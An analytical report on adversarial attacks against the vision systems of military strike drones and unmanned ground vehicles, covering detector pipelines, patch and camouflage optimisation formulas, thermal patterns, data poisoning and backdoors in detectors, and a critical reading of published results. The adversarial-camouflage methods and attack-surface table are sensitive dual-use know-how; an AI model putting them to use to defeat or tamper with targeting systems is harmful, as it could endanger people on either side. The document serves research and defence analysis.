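# Adversarial attacks on the onboard vision of military drones and unmanned vehicles

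## How unmanned platforms see, and where an attacker can interfere

An adversarial attack on onboard vision is a deliberate attempt to get the image-recognition software of a drone or unmanned ground vehicle to make mistakes. The attacker may alter what the camera records, for instance by painting a truck, or tamper with the software or the pictures it was trained on. The problem comes from academic computer vision, where researchers noticed in the early 2010s that tiny, carefully computed changes to a photograph could make an otherwise accurate model mislabel it. They later got similar results with printed patterns in front of real cameras.

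Armed forces inherited the problem when they began to put the same kind of model on weapons. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam radio links and satellite navigation, and a drone that steers onto its target by camera can finish the attack after losing its link. Such drones are now common. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites one unnamed defence source for both the number in its title, which covers three months, and the claim that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance. This report refers often to the Hornet, a small fixed-wing attack drone from the US company Perennial Autonomy, and to the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing.

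### One frame, from lens to rudder

A strike drone with onboard vision repeats the same chain of steps many times a second. Few weapons makers publish theirs, but the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems has. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the company's demonstration flights. In one of them, in the snow at Karlskoga, a small aircraft flew at around 20 metres per second while its computer processed 30 frames a second, each with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. At that speed, the aircraft moves about 70 centimetres between frames. These are the vendor's figures from a demonstration, not from combat.

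The camera turns light into a grid of numbers, three for each pixel in a colour image. Preprocessing software then shrinks the frame to the fixed size the model expects, often 640 pixels on the longer side, and rescales the brightness values. A truck that covered 60 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels wide now covers 20. Shrinking removes fine detail before the image reaches the model, including fine detail in an adversarial pattern.

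Next comes the object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class ("truck", "person") and a score. Scaleout used the smallest version of YOLOv8, one of a widely used family of open detectors that process the whole image in a single pass. An older member of the family, YOLOv5, reportedly runs on the Russian V2U attack drone, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by a Washington think tank. YOLOv5 computes an objectness score for every candidate box, which is its estimate that the box contains any object at all, and multiplies it by the probability of each class:

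score = P(object) × P(class, given an object)

The system ignores any detection whose score falls below a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives a truck an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8. The score is their product, 0.72, so the system keeps the detection. If something in the scene lowers the objectness to 0.5, the score drops to 0.40 and the system ignores the truck, even though the class probability hasn't changed. A lower threshold would restore the detection, but the system would also mistake more bushes and sheds for trucks. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, so an attacker has to lower the class scores instead.

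The class does more than label the box. A single camera has no direct measure of distance, and Scaleout's method derives it from the known size of the object with the geometry of a pinhole camera:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ height in the image

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a truck three metres high that appears ten pixels high is 300 metres away. If the detector mislabels the truck as a car and the software therefore assumes a height of 1.5 metres, the software will place the truck at half its true distance, 150 metres away.

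Once the system or its operator has chosen an object, a model called a tracker follows it from frame to frame. The tracker does not need to identify the object. On the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, the operator locks onto a target and the onboard software then follows a high-contrast moving shape. CSIS states that this software does not classify the target. The flight controller converts the position of the tracked box in the image into commands for the motors and control surfaces. The view then changes, and the same steps repeat with the next frame. Terminal guidance is automatic steering onto a selected target in the last part of the flight.

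Shumlianskyi (2026) reports in *American Hornet* that the Hornet locks on at an average of 300 to 500 metres and dives at up to 200 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the last stretch would take between five and nine seconds. The chain can tolerate some errors in that time, since one bad frame has little effect on a fast tracker. An attacker therefore needs an error that either persists over many frames or occurs just as the system commits to a target. Ordinary clutter can also defeat the chain. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic dive did not allow for small obstacles.

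### What a ground vehicle adds

An unmanned ground vehicle has to cross terrain before it can do anything else, so most of its perception serves driving. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the US military research agency DARPA, Bastian (2025) compares the sensors on two planned test vehicles, a drone and a ground vehicle. The drone has an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one. The ground vehicle has both, plus satellite positioning, radar, lidar and a vegetation index.

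Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse, and many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Two cameras side by side can also give depth, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. A vegetation index compares near-infrared light with red light, as (infrared − red) ÷ (infrared + red). Living plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb red light, so the index helps software tell tall grass, which a vehicle can drive through, from a rock of the same height.

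From these inputs, the software on Bastian's ground vehicle estimates the vehicle's position, labels the surfaces around it and records what occupies each small cube (voxel) in a 3D grid. A planner then works out which ground is passable and sends a route to the controls. An error early in this sequence causes bad driving. A phantom obstacle can stop the vehicle, and a missed ditch can end its journey. Neither failure involves target recognition. Bastian therefore measures the attackers' success by how much they reduce the vehicle's average speed, while for the drone he counts failed missions.

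Adding sensors makes some deceptions harder. For example, a painted shadow may look like a hole in a camera image, but lidar measures it as a flat surface. Each added sensor also gives the attacker another device to interfere with. A drone can approach from any direction, but Bastian lists a ground vehicle's paths as predictable, which makes the vehicle easier to ambush.

### A small computer at the end of a bad link

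All of this happens through onboard (edge) inference, which means the trained model runs on the vehicle's own computer and not on a remote server. The computer is usually a commercial product. Scaleout's aircraft carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a board that hobbyists can buy. Ukrainian military intelligence found a related Jetson Orin module when it took apart captured examples of the Russian V2U. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's description.

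The battery that powers this computer also drives the propeller, and every extra gram reduces the drone's range or the warhead it can carry. Engineers therefore choose small models and shrink them further by quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Going from 32 bits per number to 8 cuts the memory needed to a quarter. Even then, the computer has little capacity left for a second detector to check the first.

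The other constraint is the link to the operator, which may be good at launch, poor near the front and absent in the final dive, and designers plan for that. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) cites the Ukrainian Defence Ministry on drones that navigate without reliable GPS and identify targets in the final phase of flight. Helsing told journalists in July 2025 that the HX-2 finds its position by comparing hundreds of terrain features, seen through a downward-facing camera, with a stored map (Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*). A vision error can therefore send a drone to the wrong place as well as make it choose the wrong target.

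### Who picks the target

What an attack on vision achieves depends heavily on what a person still does, and "autonomous" covers at least three arrangements.

The detector may mark candidate targets on a screen for an operator to approve. *German drones for Ukraine*, published by Fakti.bg, reprints an account by German journalists who watched a Ukrainian HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. The AI identified a target, and the drone headed for it once the pilot confirmed it. A pattern that defeats the detector removes a truck's marker from the screen, but the truck is still visible in the video. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a person can easily spot a striped truck that confuses a classifier. An operator watching one video feed may well notice an unmarked truck, but an operator supervising several drones at once depends more on the markers.

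In a second arrangement, the operator selects the target by eye and the drone completes the attack on its own. The Molniya works this way. The better-known Russian Lancet is similar. Ukrainian intelligence, in a Kyiv Post report on the Lancet's components, describes it as guided by an operator in real time, while a Lancet operator cited by CSIS said he could switch on an aid called "Ira" for the final approach. The Institute for the Study of War's mid-2025 assessment, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, found that drones on both sides could memorise a target and lock onto it but could not tell one kind of target from another. A pattern computed to fool a detector is useless against a drone that doesn't have one, so the attacker has to make the tracker lose the target instead.

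A drone can also search for targets alone, with no person checking the detector's output before it strikes. The V2U is the strongest candidate for a drone that has done this in combat. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but CSIS reports that those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have corrected them in flight. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

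The missing modem is good evidence that the drone has no operator, but much weaker evidence about how it chooses targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that a camera and a Jetson make autonomous targeting possible if the models are well trained, and the hardware alone supports no stronger conclusion. CSIS also recounts an incident in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over vehicles and civilians and then attacked, which it interprets as the drones making decisions as a group. But this happened in May 2025, and the drones recovered in the following weeks still carried modems, so an operator could have been involved. CSIS's account of the software is also odd, because it names YOLOv5 but describes recognition without semantic classification, and assigning classes is a large part of what YOLOv5 does.

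### The Hornet and the HX-2: what is on record

Perennial Autonomy does not publish the Hornet's specifications, so outsiders know its hardware largely from Russian examination of wreckage. Shumlianskyi combines those findings with other open sources and lists a forward and a downward daytime camera, a satellite-navigation receiver and a choice of several radio and satellite links. He writes that on-screen prompts show the operator the types of target detected, and the operator decides which one to engage.

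An unnamed drone officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, which flies modified Hornets, gives the fullest account from a user in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. He said that the AI can recognise a type of target and engage it without the operator, but that his unit's policy is to leave the decision to strike to a person. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, made the broader claim to RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War instead stressed that the Hornet's guidance lets it select its target independently, as quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a reprint from France 24.

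These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the officer and Barros describe what the machine can do, while Brave1 describes what its users permit. None of them describes a particular strike in which no person chose the target, and Rozouvan's figure for AI-guided strikes does not separate automatic target selection from automatic steering. On this evidence, terminal guidance on the Hornet is well attested, onboard recognition is credible but rests on its users' word, and unsupervised target selection in combat is undocumented. The distinction between capability and permission matters less to an attacker than to a lawyer, because policy can change quickly without any change to the model.

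It is unclear whether the HX-2 carried the AI functions that Helsing advertises. On its *HX-2* page, the company describes a drone that can "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal", with a human in or on the loop for critical decisions. But according to a German Defence Ministry presentation of November 2025, which Bloomberg saw and Kyiv Post summarised, Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the AI components for terminal guidance, midcourse guidance and visual target acquisition. Helsing rejected many of the findings Bloomberg put to it, and a ministry spokeswoman said the leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document.

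Later reports on the HX-2 are mixed. The German newspaper WELT obtained a Ukrainian document that recorded five hits in 14 attempts, and Militarnyi's summary of the WELT report lists limited target acquisition and unstable video among the causes. Helsing replied that the drone's hit rate was close to 100 per cent in tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya (both figures appear in Geekweek's *Niemieckie drony HX-2 są do bani?*). In November 2026 the HX-2 passed live-fire trials with the German armed forces. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the procurement office disclosed neither the number of shots nor the success rate, and that qualification is still incomplete. The trials covered the approach and the warhead, so they provide little evidence of how well the drone finds targets for itself, and Höller mentions no test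 against an opponent who tries to deceive it.

According to Scaleout, one of its drones ranked several objects and struck an armoured engineering vehicle without communication. But Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

### The basic attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the textbook case the attacker takes an image x with the correct answer y and looks for a small change δ that makes the model f as wrong as possible:

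maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the model. The attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to increase this error. ε caps the size of the change so that a person would not notice it.

An attacker can't edit the pixels inside an enemy drone's camera without breaking into it, so physical attacks use an adversarial patch. This is a printed or painted pattern, computed against a model, that causes the model to make errors when the patch is in view. The patch can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the scene and must still work at a distance, in changing light, when dirty, and after the image is shrunk for the detector.

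Both are evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something false, such as that a certain vehicle is background. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a poisoned detector might find every tank during testing but miss those with a particular mark on the turret. An attacker who can alter the model file may plant a backdoor without changing the training data.

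The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the method. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute exactly how each change to the image changes the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the internals and must either try inputs and observe the outputs, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Attackers on the ground cannot see the scores of an enemy drone in flight, so repeated trial and error is difficult unless they have captured a working one.

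### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

Armies used camouflage and decoys long before there were vision models to attack. Ordinary camouflage reduces the contrast between an object and its background, and is usually designed against the human eye or a thermal sight. A decoy supplies a false object. A computed attack differs from both because its pattern has been optimised against a model or a substitute for one. The pattern may therefore work even when soldiers can easily see it.

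In practice the categories overlap, because a detector can fail on a pattern that nobody computed. Models do badly on inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike their training examples. Humphreys used this term for the striped Russian trucks of 2026. RFE/RL also mentions the tyres that Russian crews laid on the wings of parked aircraft, which a US Central Command technology officer described as a difficulty for many vision models. Someone who tries paint schemes, watches which trucks survive and repeats the successful schemes is carrying out a crude black-box search, with or without a computer. Bastian's presentation does not separate the categories sharply either. A slide on attacks against infrared target recognition shows a decoy and camouflage as examples of "physically realizable adversarial attacks".

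Jamming differs from an attack on vision in that it drowns out a radio link or satellite signal and leaves the camera image untouched. The Azov officer put electronic warfare at roughly a tenth of the overall effort against drones, with the rest including nets, interceptors and men with shotguns. Jamming can help an attack on vision succeed by cutting off the operator who would have noticed the deception. Bastian's plan for the drone exercise includes this combination, using electronic warfare to remove human control and then manipulated sensor input to misdirect the autonomous functions that remain.

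### Where an attacker can enter

Bastian's presentation also contains a diagram of a military AI system, from sensor to running model, with eight numbered points of attack. It covers the developer's side as well as the battlefield, so some of the attacks happen months before the flight they affect and many kilometres away. The eight points fall into five groups according to where the attacker intervenes. The diagram does not number updates separately, but it shows the sender and receiver through which a new model would pass.

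| Entry point | What the attacker does | Numbers in the diagram | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Places a patch, a backdoor trigger or misleading paint in the camera's view | 8 | The target vehicle or the terrain around it |
| Sensor | Blinds or misleads a sensor, or corrupts the feed between sensor and model | 2, 3, 6 | Line of sight or radio range; for the feed, the onboard electronics or software |
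| Data | Stages scenes that the opponent will record and train on, or alters stored images and labels | 1, 4 | Places where the opponent gathers images, or the developer's database |
| Model file | Alters the model to plant hidden behaviour, or probes it for information about its internals and training data | 5, 7 | The developer's systems to alter it; a working copy or its outputs to probe it |
| Update | Corrupts or replaces a new model on its way to the vehicle | None | The distribution server, the maintenance computer or the link |

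## Patterns and paint that hide vehicles from object detectors

A truck crew can attack a drone's detector with paint or printed paper if the pattern lowers the detector's scores at the distances and angles from which the drone sees the truck. Researchers can reliably compute such patterns against a detector that runs on their own computer. They have much less evidence that the patterns still work outdoors, and most of it comes from tests on civilian cars.

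### Computing a patch

The program that computes a patch uses a trained detector, which it leaves unchanged. It pastes a rectangle of random colours onto photographs of the target, runs the detector and calculates how making each pixel in the rectangle slightly more red, green or blue would change the detection score. It then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score and repeats the process with the adjusted rectangle.

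Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, applied this method to cars seen from above. For each training image i, they looked for the patch P with the smallest loss:

Lᵢ(P) = max(Sᵢ) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

Sᵢ contains every objectness score the detector produces for image i with the patch in place. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018 and proposes thousands of boxes per image, many of which overlap on the same car. It misses the car only when all of the car's boxes score below the confidence threshold, so the program always tries to lower the score of whichever box currently has the highest.

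NPS is the non-printability score. A screen can show colours that ink cannot reproduce, and a pattern that relied on them would look different on paper. The score takes the distance from each pixel p in the patch to the nearest colour c in a set of printable colours, and adds up these distances:

NPS(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖

TV stands for total variation and penalises abrupt changes of colour. For each pixel and colour channel, it compares the value with two neighbours:

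TV(P) = Σ √[(p − next pixel down)² + (p − next pixel across)²]

A pixel whose red value differs by 0.3 from one neighbour and 0.4 from the other adds 0.5 to the sum. The penalty favours larger areas of similar colour, which print more accurately and which a distant camera can still resolve. The weights δ and γ set how much the two penalties count relative to the objectness score.

A pattern computed for a single photograph tends to fail once the camera moves, so before each run the program randomly changes the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast and adds noise. Over many runs, it settles on a pattern that lowers the score on average across these simulated views. The choice of views affects the pattern. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, rotated their patches through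 a full circle because a parked aircraft can face any direction in an aerial photograph. The finished patterns were mostly circular. Both teams used white-box attacks.

### Results on screen

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) repeated and extended this work with the same loss. Woo and Lee also attacked YOLOv3, which they had fine-tuned on overhead photographs of cars. Their roof patch was the size of an A0 poster (1.19 by 0.84 metres). A second design placed three strips around the car rather than on it, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The last design kept only the two strips along the sides.

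Woo and Lee pasted the patches into photographs of a side street and measured the effect in two ways. The average objectness reduction is the fall in each car's score as a share of its original score. Mean average precision (mAP) combines how many of the cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, so a successful attack lowers it. These are their results for images without added weather:

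| Placement | Pattern | Average objectness reduction | Detector's mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | None | None | 56.2% |
| Roof | Random colours | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Roof | Computed | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof | Computed with simulated weather | 53.8% | 4.1% |
| Three strips around the car | Random colours | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Three strips around the car | Computed | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Three strips around the car | Computed with simulated weather | 79.4% | 4.9% |
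| Two side strips | Random colours | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Two side strips | Computed | 67.4% | 10.9% |
| Two side strips | Computed with simulated weather | 66.5% | 5.5% |

Woo and Lee name the three strips as the best digital attack because they reduced objectness by 85.51 per cent, but the roof patch did slightly better by mAP. The two measures can disagree because an average doesn't show how the reduction is spread across cars. Suppose two cars each score 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5. A patch that lowers both scores to 0.4 hides both cars, with an average reduction of 56 per cent. If another patch lowers one score to zero and the other to 0.6, the average reduction is 67 per cent, but the detector still finds the second car.

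The same disagreement between objectness and mAP affects Woo and Lee's conclusion about weather. When computing some patches, they added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light to prepare the pattern for real conditions. These patches reduced objectness less than the others in every comparison, and Woo and Lee conclude that the weather training did not help. They suggest that such varied images pull the pattern in conflicting directions. But the weather-trained patches lowered the detector's mAP more in every comparison, whether or not the test images contained weather. The results show only that weather training did not reliably help. Bad weather itself helped the attacker, cutting the detector's mAP from 56.2 to 34.2 per cent with no patch in the picture.

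Much of the effect on this detector came from covering or surrounding the car with something unfamiliar, which takes no computation, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop in performance mainly to the computed patterns. On the roof, random colours alone lowered mAP by 36 percentage points, compared with 50 for the computed patch. When they varied the smoothness penalty for the three strips, the objectness reduction was 33 per cent with no penalty, about 80 per cent with a moderate one, and 47 per cent with the heaviest, which turned the strips an almost uniform colour.

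### Results on the street

The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper come from Du and colleagues. The table cites their 2021 work, and all eleven ratios and the frame totals are identical, although the text presents the filming as part of the new study. The paper therefore contains no outdoor test of the patches that Woo and Lee computed themselves. Du and colleagues' own digital results were in the same order, with 81 per cent for the strips and 71 per cent for the roof patch, so the comparison between digital and physical results still makes sense, though it is five years old.

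Du and colleagues printed their patches on coated paper and filmed three cars at two locations. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone hovering at 60 metres. They divided the car's mean objectness score with the patch by its mean score without the patch, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

In the side street, the roof patches produced ratios between 0.197 and 0.343, in sun and shade and on both parked and moving cars. The strips did worse, with ratios of 0.429 and 0.748 for the grey and white cars parked in the sun, against 0.251 and 0.285 for roof patches in the same conditions. Woo and Lee plausibly explain that strips on the ground only work in the right position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. But the claim that the roof patch works better outdoors is based on only these two pairs of measurements.

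The range of 0.197 to 0.343 in Woo and Lee's abstract also excludes the car park results. The roof patches there had ratios of 0.208 on a blue car in the shade, 0.509 on the grey car in the sun and 0.746 on the white car in the sun. At a ratio of 0.343, a car with an original score of 0.9 would fall to about 0.31, well below a threshold of 0.5. At 0.746 it would still score 0.67, and the detector would normally find it.

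The test conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had access to the detector's internals and computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. The printed patches were clean and the cars were in plain view. They report no result for a printed random pattern, so their results don't show how much of the outdoor effect came from computing the pattern. Woo and Lee acknowledge further limits: a single detector, few cars and places, and no test of moving shadows or of patches partly hidden by trees or buildings.

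### How many pixels the pattern gets

A drone hunting for trucks first sees them from much farther away than 60 metres. For illustration, take a camera with pixels 3 micrometres wide behind a 30 mm lens. The width that one pixel covers at the target is

distance × pixel width ÷ focal length = 1,000 m × 0.000003 m ÷ 0.03 m = 0.1 m

At 1,000 metres, the 1.19 by 0.84 metre roof patch would then cover about 12 by 8 pixels if it faced the camera squarely. At 100 metres, it would cover about 119 by 84. If preprocessing shrank the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, the patch would cover about 4 by 3 pixels at 1,000 metres and 40 by 28 at 100 metres. Du and colleagues designed the patch with 200 by 160 pixels, so at 1,000 metres each camera pixel would blend more than 300 of the designed ones, even before the frame was shrunk.

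A low viewing angle further reduces the visible detail. A flat roof patch 84 centimetres deep appears only about 29 centimetres deep when seen from 20 degrees above the horizon, which spans three pixels at 1,000 metres.

The truck is much larger than the patch. Seen from the side at 1,000 metres, an eight-metre truck would span 80 pixels, or 27 after the image is shrunk. Detectors are expected to handle objects of that size. The median labelled object spans 34 pixels in VisDrone, the public collection of drone photographs that Van Etten (2022) used to test patches in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. The detector may therefore be able to find the truck during part of the approach, while the patch is still a small blur.

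As the drone comes closer, the patch gains detail, but its size in the image may no longer match the sizes it was computed for. Adhikari and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch on satellite images of aircraft. A patch a fifth as wide and high as the box around the aircraft reduced the detector's average precision by 47 percentage points more than a random pattern of the same size. At half that width and height, the same design's advantage over random colours was only 24 points. The larger random pattern alone lowered average precision to 52 per cent. A patch next to the aircraft was much weaker than one on top. The team tested the patches only digitally and never printed one.

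### TNO's test at one to five kilometres

Another TNO study seems at first to contradict the pixel arithmetic. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, worked with recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, that drove in circles 1,000 to 5,000 metres from the camera. They used the recordings up to 4,500 metres. They computed their attack on daytime infrared video from 1,500 metres only and then tried it on the other distances:

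| Distance | mAP without attack | mAP with attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The reduction did not shrink with distance. The perfect score at 4,500 metres is weak evidence, because the detector found hardly anything there even without an attack. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95 per cent for this test, but the median of the seven values is 90 per cent.

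The result is weak evidence about paint, however, because the attack changes the camera image and not the vehicle. It adds a faint digital pattern to the whole frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. This pattern stays the same size in pixels whether the tank is one kilometre away or four, whereas a painted pattern would shrink in the image as the tank got farther away. An attacker would also have to break into the feed between camera and model. The paper lists access during maintenance or over-the-air updates as possible routes, but describes a successful white-box attack on a well-protected military system as unlikely.

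The study shows that a detector of this type fails easily when the attacker controls its input. Random noise of the same strength lowered the mAP by only about 1 per cent, so the computed pattern caused nearly all of the effect. An attacker using paint cannot expect similar results at such distances.

### Covering the whole vehicle

A pattern that covers the entire vehicle gives the attacker more pixels to change and stays visible from more directions. Researchers have computed such patterns since at least 2018. They usually wrap a pattern around a three-dimensional model of a car in a simulator, render it from many angles and adjust the pattern with the same kind of loss. *R-PGA* (2026) uses a model made of many small, soft blobs of colour with adjustable lighting, so the computation can cover different lighting conditions as well as different viewpoints.

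The simulated tests are thorough. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), the virtual camera circled the car in two-degree steps at eight elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, for a total of 1,440 viewing directions. The physical test was more modest, with patterns printed on 1:24 scale models of an Audi, each about 20 centimetres long. A test at that scale can show whether a pattern survives printing and a real lens, but it cannot reproduce haze over a kilometre of air, mud on the panels or cargo under a tarpaulin. Du and colleagues complained in 2021 that earlier attacks on cars used simulators and, at most, toy cars.

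The 2025 study computed its pattern on YOLOv3 and tested it on detectors with quite different designs, including YOLOX from 2021 and DETR, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) optimises its pattern against several detectors at once. It also hides parts of the pattern during the computation so that the effect doesn't depend on a single area of the car. The paper reports that the pattern consistently deceived detectors outdoors and from many sides. These results are encouraging for an attacker, but neither study tested a detector trained on military vehicles by an opponent who expected the attack.

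YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so a patch against it has to lower the class scores. Van Etten tested a patch that attacked only the class scores of an older detector. It lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines correct and false detections, from 0.55 on unpatched vehicles to 0.29, close to the 0.25 of his most effective patch. The lack of an objectness score is therefore unlikely to protect YOLOv8 much. But the test counted it as a failure when the detector called a car a van, and a drone that attacks any vehicle would still have a target.

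Van Etten's main result is that patches meant to hide vehicles can be easier to detect than the vehicles themselves. He computed 24 patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses, pasted them into drone photographs and trained a second detector to find the patches. It scored 0.68 on average, 24 per cent higher than the score for the bare vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were easier to detect. The second detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12, and he suggests that they looked too different from the patches in its training data. An unusual pattern can therefore defeat both detectors until the defender collects examples of it.

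Recent work tries to make the patterns less conspicuous. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) takes colours and textures from the vehicle's surroundings so that the camouflage also looks natural to people. One version works less well in pictures taken at ground level, where the pixels next to the vehicle may show something far behind it. A drone approaching at a shallow angle would have a similar view. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate wearable patterns for soldiers, including one based on the word "trunk", and report that these reduce detection by both people and models.

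For parked vehicles, the pattern can instead go on the surroundings. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that aerial detectors rely heavily on an object's surroundings, so they placed the pattern only around the target. They report good results outdoors. The method does not work for a moving vehicle, and Du and colleagues' results with strips suggest that it tolerates little error in placement.

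### Patterns for thermal cameras

Many military drones also carry a thermal camera, which records the heat radiation that objects emit, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Printed colours barely affect it. The radiated power per unit of area follows the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

M = ε · σ · T⁴

T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the material radiates. An attacker can therefore create a thermal pattern by heating or cooling parts of the surface, or by using materials with different emissivities.

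Temperature is hard to control because heat spreads through metal and fabric, and sun, wind and a running engine constantly add or remove it. *AdvDyn* (2026) identifies blurred edges and thermal drift as basic weaknesses of fixed heat patterns. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) adds that hot or cold materials cannot reproduce the fine textures on which visible-light attacks depend, so thermal attacks must use simpler shapes.

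Emissivity is more promising. A panel at 27 °C with an emissivity of 0.6 radiates a third less heat than one at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.9. A camera set up for the higher emissivity would read the first panel as about −2 °C if no other heat reached it. In practice, the panel also reflects heat from the sky and the ground, so its apparent temperature depends on the weather and the angle. *AdvDyn* proposes surfaces whose emissivity changes with an electrical signal, so that the pattern can adapt while the vehicle's temperature stays the same. Unlike paint, such a surface needs power and electronics on the vehicle.

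*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) notes that the earlier attacks it lists, which used a board of light bulbs, special clothing, and hot or cold blocks, all targeted pedestrians or model cars rather than real vehicles. The researchers recorded the heat pattern of a real car and used it to build a three-dimensional thermal model, from which they computed their stickers.

To hide a vehicle from a drone with both a daylight and a thermal camera, an attacker would have to fool both cameras with the same surface. In tests by Van Lier and colleagues, an overlay designed for visible light transferred poorly to infrared video, lowering the mAP by only 7 per cent by day and 2 per cent at night. The tests used a separate detector for each kind of video, so these figures reflect a change of model as well as sensor.

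### Where people and detectors disagree

Ordinary camouflage sometimes defeats a detector in pictures where a person easily sees the target. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) compared human observers with YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector. They pasted a soldier into photographs of Dutch dunes and an Amsterdam street, in suits of a single average colour or with a blotchy fractal pattern. Six people, including two of the researchers, looked for the soldier in 64 of the pictures. They also indicated how far to the side they could look and still recognise a person.

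The detector's scores mostly matched how easily people could spot the soldier. In pictures with higher scores, people tended to find the soldier faster (a rank correlation of −0.65 between score and search time) and could do so from farther away (0.76). In 14 frames from a film of a real soldier in a forest, the score's correlation with viewing distance was 0.58, but its correlation with search time was too weak to count as evidence.

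The detector and human observers disagreed about the fractal suit in dune colours. At long range, the detector performed much as it did on the plain suits. At close range, with the soldier large in the picture, it often failed to find a person, although people still could. The researchers suspect that the high-contrast blotches broke up the outlines of arms and legs, which the detector needed but people did not. Against the street, the detector's score for this suit even rose with distance.

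The test used soldiers and one small model, so it cannot show how a detector responds to a painted truck. The result does make it more believable that bold paint, such as the Russian stripes of 2026, could confuse a model even if the pattern was designed without computation.

### From single frames to a whole flight

Most of these experiments score a detector picture by picture, but a drone sees the same truck in hundreds of frames. Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern hides a truck in 90 per cent of frames and that the camera takes 30 frames in a second. If every frame were an independent trial, the chance of at least one detection in that second would be

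1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A pattern with a 90 per cent success rate would thus fail in almost every second of video against a system that needs one detection to alert its operator or start tracking. If the system needs five detections in a row before it reacts, the chance of such a run in a second's 30 frames is only about 0.02 per cent.

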